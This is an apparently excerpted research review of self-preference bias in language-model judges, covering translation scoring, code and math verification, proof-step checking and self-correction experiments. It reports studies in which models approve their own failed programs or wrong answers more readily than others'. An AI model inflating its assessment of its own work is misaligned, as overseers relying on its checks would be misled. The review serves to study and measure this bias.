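Much of the material for such a study is already public. GPT-4.1 was both a translator and a judge at WMT 2025. For 14 language pairs, each translation the organisers chose for human evaluation has two sets of human error marks. A researcher could prompt GPT-4.1 to mark errors in its own translations and its competitors', then do the same with an unrelated judge of similar ability.

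UvA-MT, a system built on Google's Gemma 3, entered WMT 2025 as both a translator and an evaluator, and it scored its own translations. Like Prism-src, it scored translations by their average probability per word piece, but its developers had adjusted those probabilities to track quality more closely. On the language pairs with human references, UvA-MT's scores agreed with the human ratings less than those of any other main submission. But that result covers the output of about 20 translation systems, so it does not show whether UvA-MT favoured its own translations.

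### Three models that judge one another

When human annotators are unavailable, researchers can compare a model's scores with another model's. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a paper on translating classical languages, shows the limits of doing this with only two judges. The translation system's internal judge scored the system's output higher than a separate judge did in all 12 test conditions, by 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points. The paper treats the gap as self-preference, but the separate judge may simply have been stricter. The separate judge was also inconsistent. On 96% of items, its reported score differed from the score implied by the errors it had marked, by an average of 16 points.

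Distinguishing leniency from self-preference requires having several models judge one another's translations as well as their own. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The models translated into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, and from English into Bemba and Aymara, with 200 texts in each direction.

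The researchers chose languages on which models have had relatively little training because translations between major languages left too little room for scores to differ. On Chinese–English, each model still gave its own translations the highest average score, but the averages Gemini gave the three translators all fell between 5.998 and the maximum of 6.

A judge saw a source text and one translation, wrote an explanation and gave a score from 1 to 6. It never saw two translations side by side. For each source text, the researchers turned the three scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and then averaged the ranks over all the texts. They defined self-bias as

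bias = rank the model gives itself − mean rank the other two models give it

A negative figure means that a model ranks itself more favourably than its peers do. (The definition builds on earlier work which found that self-bias grows when a model repeatedly revises its own output.)

The study separated two ways a model could gain an advantage, by judging the translations and by writing the test texts. In one condition, the models judged translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200. In another, each model wrote a set of test texts, all three models translated them, and MetricX, which is not built on any of the three, scored the translations. In the final condition, the model that wrote the test texts also judged the translations.

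In the combined condition, these were the average ranks for translation into English:

| Translations by | Gemini writes and judges | GPT-4.1 writes and judges | Claude writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. Claude gave its own translations an average rank of 1.12, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 gave them 1.56 and 1.78 and both ranked Claude last. Claude's self-bias is the average rank it gave itself minus the mean of the other two judges' averages, or 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55. The averages are all below 2, the middle rank, because judges often gave two translations the same score and tied translations shared the better rank.

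The next table shows the self-bias in each condition.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging only, into English | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Judging only, out of English | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Writing the test texts only, into English | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writing the test texts only, out of English | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Both, into English | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

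(For translation of Gemini's test texts into English, a second table in the paper gives −0.17 instead of −0.12.) For translation out of English, the combined figures for the two languages ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction.

Only the judging-only condition isolates self-evaluation. When MetricX scores the translations, no model judges its own work. A model may really be better at translating texts it wrote, in which case the scores are correct but the choice of texts unfairly favors that model.

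Xu and colleagues also found that models wrote easier texts when they had to supply a reference translation at the same time, probably because a model avoids writing what it cannot translate. Gemini's average MetricX error score on Bemba was 8.5 on texts written without a reference and 2.7 on texts written with one. The bias in the combined condition remained when the models wrote only the source texts.

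The figures only partly support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the two advantages compound. For all three models, the combined bias is larger than the bias from test texts alone. It is larger than the bias from judging alone for Claude, but smaller for Gemini and GPT-4.1. The researchers caution that the judging-only condition used different source texts, so the figures are not directly comparable. A fairer test would have each model judge translations of both its own texts and the other models' texts.

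Ties can also make a judge seem to favour itself. A judge that gives many equal scores will place every system near first, including itself, and so will seem more self-favouring than a judge that gives fewer ties. In Xu and colleagues' results on chatbot answers, for example, GPT-4.1's self-bias with English prompts was −0.21, but it also gave its rivals better ranks than the other judges did, by 0.12 for Gemini and 0.11 for Claude. General leniency therefore accounted for roughly half of its apparent self-preference.

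Leniency is unlikely to explain the translation results. If each judge improved every system's rank by some fixed amount, the lenient judges would have negative self-bias, the strict ones would have positive self-bias, and the three figures would add up to zero. In the judging-only condition for translation into English, all three are negative and add up to −1.05.

The models disagreed much less about weaker translators. All three ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third on Bemba. Gemini gave Gemma, which also comes from Google, an average rank of 1.13, between GPT-4.1's 1.11 and Claude's 1.16. Gemini's ranking shows no sign of the family preference that Gao and colleagues found, though large differences in translation quality may have limited its effect on the ranks.

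### Why the bias appeared only in translation into English

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the texts that models write in languages they handle poorly. These texts were less varied than human ones, and each model's texts were more like one another than like other models' texts, even when the topics differed. By the researchers' criterion, which counts repeated four-word sequences, 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's got stuck in loops, but none of Claude's did.

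In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times. When it translated the text into English, it replaced the repetition with a sensible phrase about "various other activities". Gemini repaired its own faulty Bemba texts in this way 19% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1 and 5% for Claude. This gave Gemini a small advantage on the tests it had written.

The researchers then compared the 50 most repetitive texts from each model with the 50 most varied. With MetricX as the judge, the bias was weaker on the varied texts, going from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.21 to 0.05 for Claude. This is good evidence that repetitive writing contributes to the bias from test texts. When the models also judged the translations, much more of the bias remained on the varied texts, at −0.25 for Gemini, −0.27 for GPT-4.1 and −0.60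 for Claude.

Repetitive source texts cannot explain the judging-only result, because people wrote those texts and all three models translated the same ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may recognise its own style in its translations and reward it. But the bias appeared in translations into English, a language in which the three models' own texts were varied and differed little in their range of vocabulary. Repetitive or peculiar wording should be more common when the models write Bemba or Aymara, so if it caused the bias, the bias should have been stronger in translations from English. The judges showed almost no bias there. A judge could still respond to subtler features of its own English.

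A shared error fits the pattern better, with the model misreading the source in the same way when it translates and when it judges. A model that misunderstands a Bemba sentence may approve its own wrong translation, while other models, which are likely to misunderstand different sentences, mark it down.

The same could happen with translations from English into Bemba, but the judges may be too weak in Bemba to distinguish between translations. Their ranks would then be close to random and show no bias. Almaghout and colleagues found very little agreement between any annotators, human or model, on translations from English into Maasai, another language with little training data.

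*M-GATE* (2026) offers some indirect support. In this benchmark, models translated English sentences into another language and back, and three small models then judged whether the final English sentence kept the original meaning. The judges compared two English sentences, so they could not misread a foreign source. When a judge scored its own exact model, its score exceeded the average of the other two judges' scores by only 0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.056). The wider tendency to favour models from the same provider came almost entirely from the Google judge. The models and scoring differ from those in Xu and colleagues' study, so the comparison is only suggestive.

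None of Xu and colleagues' judges had a human reference translation. Providing one could help to distinguish between the explanations for the bias. A reference should remove most of a bias caused by misreadings that the translator and judge share, but less of a bias caused by a judge's response to its own style.

### What agreement between models can show

Xu and colleagues compared each model's scores for its own output with the average of two other models' scores. This comparison can show that the scores differ, but not that the model's own scores are wrong. Human annotators can show that a score is wrong, within the limits of their own disagreements. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings would help to separate self-preference from real differences in quality.

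With so few judges, the model that is right can look the most biased. Suppose that one model correctly translates *Er hat einen Kater* as "He has a hangover" and two others write "He has a tomcat". The first model ranks its own translation first and the other two joint second. Each of the other models ranks the two tomcat translations joint first and the hangover translation third. The correct model's self-bias, the rank it gives itself minus the average rank the others give it, is 1 − 3 = −2. For each of the other models it is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

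The measure therefore counts mistakes by a model's peers as well as its own. The judging-only result is evidence of self-preference, because each of the three models favours itself relative to the other two, and no single model's superiority could produce that pattern in all three. But the result does not show how far any of them overrates its translations. It also cannot show whether a model is less able to tell better translations from worse ones when they are its own, because each judge scored only one of its own translations for each source text.

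Models can also agree and all be wrong. Almaghout and colleagues found that about 60% of the 2025 translations from English into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The human annotators consistently gave these translations zero, but all four models gave them high scores, despite being explicitly instructed to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety. Comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed this error.

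## Tests on problems with checkable answers

In the translation studies, somebody has to decide which translation is better, and that decision may be wrong. Tasks with checkable answers largely avoid this problem. A mathematics problem has a known answer, a program passes or fails a test, and a short script can check whether a text follows an instruction to use no commas. Researchers can therefore count how often a model approves its own mistakes. To show self-bias, they still have to show that the model would have caught comparable mistakes by another author.

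### When a model is right to prefer itself

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that self-preference is often deserved. The researchers gave 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families competition mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven others, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured accuracy only on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

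Models that solved more problems were also better judges. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on knowledge questions and 0.90 in programming. The better solvers also preferred their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time. On the other two tasks, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81% and 89%. Chen and colleagues call a model's preference for its own correct answer legitimate self-preference.

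Harmful self-preference occurs when a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong answer with another model's correct one, it chose its own in 86% of comparisons on mathematics questions and 73% on knowledge questions.

The 97% and the 86% are compatible because Qwen was rarely wrong. If we pool the seven opponents, the two figures imply that Qwen had the correct answer in about 96 of every 100 pairs. It voted for itself in nearly all of those, and in three or four of the four pairs it got wrong. A judge that always voted for itself would have scored about 96% on the same measure. The 97% is therefore good evidence that most of Qwen's votes for itself were correct, but very weak evidence that it could recognize when its own answer was wrong.

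Stronger models had a higher harmful rate in mathematics and on knowledge questions. Difficulty could explain this, since strong models fail mainly on hard problems, where any judge might be fooled. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the control described earlier, which swaps in another model's wrong answer. In mathematics, the control removed about 99% of the measured self-preference on average, and only two of the 11 judges still clearly favoured their own wrong answers, compared with seven on knowledge questions.

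Qwen2.5-72B was among them on both tasks. It was about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, although it had only 20 wrong mathematics answers to test. Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though less certain, results when both models had given the same wrong answer. This suggests that judges don't favor their own answers to multiple-choice questions only because they believe the option they chose is right. The researchers suggest that judges may instead respond to a style of argument learned in post-training.

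### Approving code that fails its tests

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that decide whether a single output meets a stated requirement, a different task from choosing between two outputs. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Running the programs showed which judgments were correct.

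The researchers measured how often a judge marked a program's failed tests as passed. They divided this rate for the judge's own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated model families. A ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient on its own failures.

| Judge | Own failures approved | Unrelated models' failures approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
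| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku approved the same share of their own failed programs, but GPT-5's ratio is much higher because it almost never approved other models'. Gemma approved about half of all failed programs regardless of which model wrote them, so its ratio of 1 doesn't mean it is a good judge.

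GPT-5 was also the best of the 12 models at programming, so its failures may have been the hardest to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this in several ways. They grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the groups that contained most of its failures. They also compared GPT-5 with one strong rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to approve its own failure as Claude Sonnet's, and 12.3 times as likely to approve its own as Qwen's. However, two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, and one bug may be easier to spot than the other.

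Other judges' verdicts show that difficulty played a part. GPT-oss-120B, an open model also made by OpenAI, approved about 30% of GPT-5's failures and 20% of its own. The two models may share blind spots because they are related. But a committee of five models from different families, in which GPT-5 had only one vote, was also 4.2 times as likely to approve GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. The committee's ratio for Gemma's programs was only 0.4. Difficulty therefore probably explains a good part of GPT-5's ratio of 20, but far from all of it.

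The size of the effect is less certain than the published intervals suggest, because they treat every test as a separate observation. GPT-5 failed only 337 tests, and each problem had 32 tests on average, so one misread problem could account for dozens of failures.

The results were much weaker for IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a script can check. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two clearly so. GPT-5 approved seven of its 32 failures, too small a sample to conclude much from. Some judges could hardly do the task. Gemma 3 27B approved 95% of its own failures and 88% of those by unrelated models, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.14 even if it had approved all of its own.

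The choice between a rate and a ratio also affects conclusions about reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often if they wrote out their reasoning first, and least often if they had been trained to reason at length. Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92% when they set its reasoning effort to low instead of the default, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56.

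Both results can be true if reasoning removes some of a judge's mistakes on its own work but more of its mistakes on other models' work. The judge then approves fewer of its own failures but favours itself more relative to other models. Roytburg and colleagues compared how judges treated their own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers, and found that reasoning helped some judges but made several Qwen models worse.

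### The same model, a relative or an unrelated model

A developer can check a model's answers with the same model, another from its family, or an unrelated one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared these choices in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science questions. The checking model read one answer, reasoned about it and marked it correct or incorrect.

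The researchers measured how much a judge would help if the solver kept producing answers until the judge accepted one. With unlimited attempts, the share of correct answers would approach the judge's precision, which here means the share of accepted answers that are correct. They define the gain as

gain = precision − solver's accuracy

In an invented example, a solver is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, its precision is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's accuracy. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, precision falls to 69% and the gain to 9 points, less than half as much.

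On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. Models that solved more problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. For the strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, the gain from self-checking was close to zero.

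Lu and colleagues suggest that bias may not fully explain that last result, because a model that has already checked its work while solving a problem gains less from checking it again. They searched the solvers' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

A solver's accuracy also limits how much it can gain from any judge, so one that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. A strong model therefore has little room to improve its own answers, but more room to improve those of the unrelated models it checks, which are often weaker. This probably exaggerates the difference between self-checking and cross-family checking for strong models. It is less likely to explain the overall order, because each solver's answers count in both groups when all the judges are included.

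Lu and colleagues also tested whether judges accept answers that resemble their own. They took pairs of models from a set of 12 and compared numerical representations of the meaning of each pair's solutions. Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across model families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. The result held with a second measure of similarity, based on the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text.

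This fits the earlier finding that judges give higher scores to similar models. But the correlation is between models rather than individual answers, and strong models may write similar solutions because they are strong. Part of the effect could therefore occur because strong models' errors are harder to detect.

### Finding the wrong step in a proof

In most of these studies, the evaluator gives one verdict on a whole answer, whereas an error annotator has to locate the errors. *Hard2Verify* comes closer to error annotation. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, counting a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake. The marking took more than 500 hours.

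Across all solutions, GPT-5 and Gemini each rejected 79% of the wrong steps. Claude rejected only 44%, mainly because it approved nearly everything. GPT-5 and Gemini both rejected the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini did poorly on its own work partly because the errors there were harder to catch.

Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's, which suggests that it was lenient as well. It may have applied a lower threshold to its own work rather than being less able to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often, but its acceptance rates varied less between authors.

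The models were much worse at locating an error than at noticing that one existed. When GPT-5 marked solutions step by step, it flagged 94% of the faulty ones. When the researchers asked it directly for the first wrong step, it answered correctly for only 63% of them. Gemini's figures were 91% and 53%. A translation judge could likewise give a bad translation a low score but mark the wrong words as errors.

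All three models could nevertheless detect some of their own errors. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so on those problems the model must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. These were leading models in 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes in such proofs, and the mistakes that remain are harder to find.

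### Errors that a model repeats every time

Checking cannot help much if the model would give the same wrong answer again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are on science and trivia questions. They took the model's most probable answer and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If all 16 had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent.

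Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, which change from one attempt to the next, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. This would raise *s*, the share of errors that repeated checks never catch, in the formula for shared errors given earlier.

The next test compared how well several methods separate wrong answers from correct ones, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results for two of the models on the science questions.

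| Method | Qwen2.5-14B, inconsistent errors | Qwen2.5-14B, self-consistent errors | Llama-3.1-8B, inconsistent errors | Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Comparing repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Reading the model's internal states | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Adding a second model's internal states | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

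Comparing repeated answers is bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because these are by definition as stable as correct answers. Asking the model for a verdict is closer to ordinary self-evaluation, and for Qwen it was little better than guessing. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict whether an answer was wrong, using the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier detected some errors that the model's own verdict missed.

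A second model helped because different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The method in the last row of the table has the second model read the first model's answer and computes a combined score from both models' internal states. Across four models and two sets of questions, this raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 1 to 10 points.

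The 9.6% figure covers one pair of models in one direction. It also understates how many errors Llama would miss as a judge, because a model can accept a wrong answer that it would not have produced. Tan and colleagues did not report how often Llama approved Qwen's errors.

The added model's size mattered at least as much as its independence from the model that wrote the answers. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier scored 0.83 using that model's own internal states, 0.87 after adding those of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.88 after adding Llama-3.1-70B's. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination used only the larger model's states. Adding either of two small models helped much less, though the Llama model again helped slightly more than the Qwen model.

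### How far the results carry over to translation

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, but a sentence can have many good translations. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In translation, the two candidates are most often both acceptable or both slightly flawed, which gives a judge more room to choose by preference. If a model has the same preferences when judging as when translating, it will favour its own output without overlooking any error.

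Roytburg and colleagues applied the same control to checkable tasks and to German–English translation, so three of their judges can be compared directly. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge voted for its own losing output than for another model's.

| Judge | Mathematics | Knowledge | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
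| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 | 8.1 |

Qwen favoured its own answers on every task, though least in translation. Llama and Gemma showed little or no self-preference on the checkable tasks but clearly preferred their own translations. A model's self-preference in mathematics is therefore a poor predictor of its self-preference in translation. The translation figures are less reliable because they depend on other models' judgments.

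Pombal and colleagues also found mixed results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written requirements, many of which are matters of opinion. They treated the majority vote of five models as the correct answer. GPT-5 raised its own score by about 5 points out of 100 relative to its treatment of other models, and Gemma 3 4B by 11, while the Llama and Claude judges approved their own failures less often than those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger for requirements in conversations about communication and emergency referrals.

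The measured bias also depended on the reference. GPT-oss-120B showed no self-preference while it was one of the five models whose vote set the reference, but removing it from the vote raised its ratio from 1.00 to 1.30. Translation studies that use a panel of models as the reference could hide a bias in the same way if the panel includes the judge or a related model.

The effect of the judgment's form probably carries over to translation better than the size of the bias does. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two texts than when they checked requirements one by one or gave a single score. Error annotation also deals with one text at a time, so studies of pairwise choices may overstate how much a model favours its own output when it marks errors.

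The type of error probably matters too. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, where a judge can test an answer without already knowing it, and least with questions of fact, where checking takes the same knowledge as answering. Translation involves both kinds of checking. A judge can find a dropped negation or a wrong number by comparing the two texts, but it can't catch a mistranslated idiom if it misunderstands the idiom too. A model should therefore be better at catching its own omissions than its own misunderstandings, though none of these studies tested this in translation.

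## Controlled experiments on authorship, familiarity and context

When a model judges its own text instead of another model's, the text usually has different errors and wording closer to what the judge would have written, and it may appear in a different part of the conversation. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these differences by changing one of them while keeping the text, or at least its quality, the same. They have worked mostly with mathematics, summaries, chat answers and story ideas. No experiment seems to have moved, reworded or relabelled a translation in this way. The only one of these studies that includes translation is Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of judges' own losing answers with other models' losing answers.

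### The same error in the model's reply and in the user's message

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing what the user wrote and what the model wrote. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used these markers to place identical errors either in the user's message, to which the model then replied, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." The model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message, but ended its reply without a correction when the mistake was in its own reply.

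The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had really made. Tsui measured how often a model reached the right final answer despite the error, and defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

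One version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recovered from 55.6% of errors in school mathematics when they were in the user's message and 36.3% when they were in its own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% in its own reply gets the same score as one that recovers from 8% and 2%.

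Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On logic and object-tracking problems, it averaged 62.8%.

The two errors are word for word the same, so the gap cannot be due to a model's own errors being harder to spot. A shared false belief cannot explain it either, because a model that believed the error would also accept it from the user.

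The result is less informative about self-evaluation than it first appears. Tsui inserted the errors into the models' replies, so the models had not written them, and nobody asked the models to check anything. A model is expected to respond to a user's message, but it can correct its own reply only by interrupting itself. Because the design cannot separate conversational role from the position of the turn, Tsui limits the claim to role and does not extend it to authorship. The benchmark also contains no correct answers for comparison, so it shows something close to a fall in recall but not whether the model has become worse at telling right from wrong or only less ready to object.

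Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that share. They missed the remaining 89% to 96% both in their own output and in the user's message. This would be expected if the models relied on the same false beliefs when generating and checking text, although some of those errors may just have been difficult.

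### Why the word "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, while "But" and "However" helped less. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 12% to 87% when "Wait" was added, slightly above the 84% it reached with reasoning on. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, which seldom includes replies that contain a mistake and then correct it, because people write and prefer polished answers. In five widely used collections of training examples, the median example contained none of the words that usually introduce a correction. In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the medians were 30 and 170 such words.

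To test this account, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such output, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it had probably learned to correct itself rather than learned new facts. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The effect is therefore probably weaker in current leading models, most of which have had this kind of training.

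Tsui also looked for the effect in the internal states of two small models. For each model, Tsui averaged the difference between its states when an error was in the user's message and when the same error was in its own output. Shifting the states in the direction of this difference, toward those for user errors, raised the correction rate, while random shifts of the same size mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the states in this direction, so the word seems to work in a different way.

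Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state carries over from word to word, and summarise it in a number ρ (the spectral radius), which is above 1 if the disturbance grows and below 1 if it fades. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait", with a strength κ between 0 and 1, removes it when

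κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

These two claims are inconsistent. If ρ is 1.5, the threshold is −0.2, so any word would remove the blind spot. The threshold is positive only when ρ is below 1, where there is no blind spot under the theory. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, and then reverses it without a valid reason. The theory treats the user's error as text and the model's error as a disturbance of its internal state, although Tsui inserted both as text. The reported match with measured blind spots, to within about 3%, does not resolve these problems.

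### Asking the model to check

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed one weakness of the benchmark by explicitly asking models to audit earlier work. In the baseline condition, the model's earlier reasoning contained a wrong claim. In the other conditions, the researchers added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model named the claim and rejected it.

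Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of 30 wrong calculations in the baseline condition and 87% when the copy was in memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93%. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best placement raised the rejection rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Gains were smallest in two combinations where the model already rejected most of the claims, one of which used a reasoning model.

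The comparison is flawed because the copy repeats the claim and draws attention to it, while the baseline has no copy. In a further test with Qwen2.5-72B, marking the claim with brackets or tags that implied no change of speaker produced part of the gain, and the new role added the rest. Some of the benefit that Chen, Su and colleagues attribute to the role may therefore come from highlighting the claim.

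Models in the baseline condition often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim. That may be good enough for a mathematics assistant, but an error annotator fails at its task if it marks nothing, even if it can produce the correct translation.

For translation, the practical question is where the text stands when the model annotates it. A typical annotation prompt starts a new conversation and puts the source and translation in the user's message, even if the same model wrote the translation. These experiments give no reason to expect a blind spot there. They are more relevant when a model translates a text and then gets a request to check it in the same conversation. (*Cross-Context Review*, from 2026, proposes reviewing in a fresh session for this reason.)

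Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model more confident. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then had a chance to reconsider. Its first answer was either visible or replaced with "xx", and the second prompt sometimes included advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed or disagreed with that answer. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first one was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice.

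Seeing the answer also raised the probability Gemma assigned to it, although the model had no new information about the city. This is a form of score inflation, and difficulty cannot explain it because the questions were the same in both conditions. But the same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A translation model asked to review its visible draft might therefore stick to the draft when nobody objects and change it too readily when somebody does.

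### Does the judge recognise its own text?

Before these experiments on position, the best-known explanation of self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this explanation by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written.

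GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When any two of the models compared their summaries, the rates at which each preferred its own added up to more than 100%. This could not happen if both applied the same standard, but without human ratings it was impossible to tell which model was wrong.

The researchers then changed how well the judges recognised their own summaries, without changing the summaries. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified their own summaries with over 90% accuracy. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly in a straight line with recognition. Training on one collection of news articles carried over to the other. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries or counting vowels, fell on the same line.

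The summaries stayed the same, so their quality cannot explain the change in preference. But the training rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the model may have kept choosing its own when asked to compare the quality of the same kinds of text. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference.

Recognition was also much weaker when the models were shown one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries reasonably well, and even it almost never labeled a summary as its own. Explicit self-recognition is therefore less likely to matter in error annotation than in pairwise comparisons, though a model's own style might still affect its judgments when it can't report recognizing that style.

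### When uncertainty looks like self-preference

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with the control described earlier. GPT-5 decided which summary in each pair was better. The last column of the table shows how much more often a judge voted for its own losing summaries than for other models' losing summaries.

| Judge | News collection | Votes for its own losing summary | Difference from other models' losing summaries |
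|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 46.8% | −22.2 points |
| GPT-4 | XSum | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | XSum | 50.0% | −19.8 points |

The judges voted for their own losing summaries about half the time, but they voted for other models' losing summaries even more often. A judge that cannot tell which summary is better, and so guesses, would probably vote for the losing one about half the time. A measure based only on the judge's own losing texts counts each of those chance votes as favouritism.

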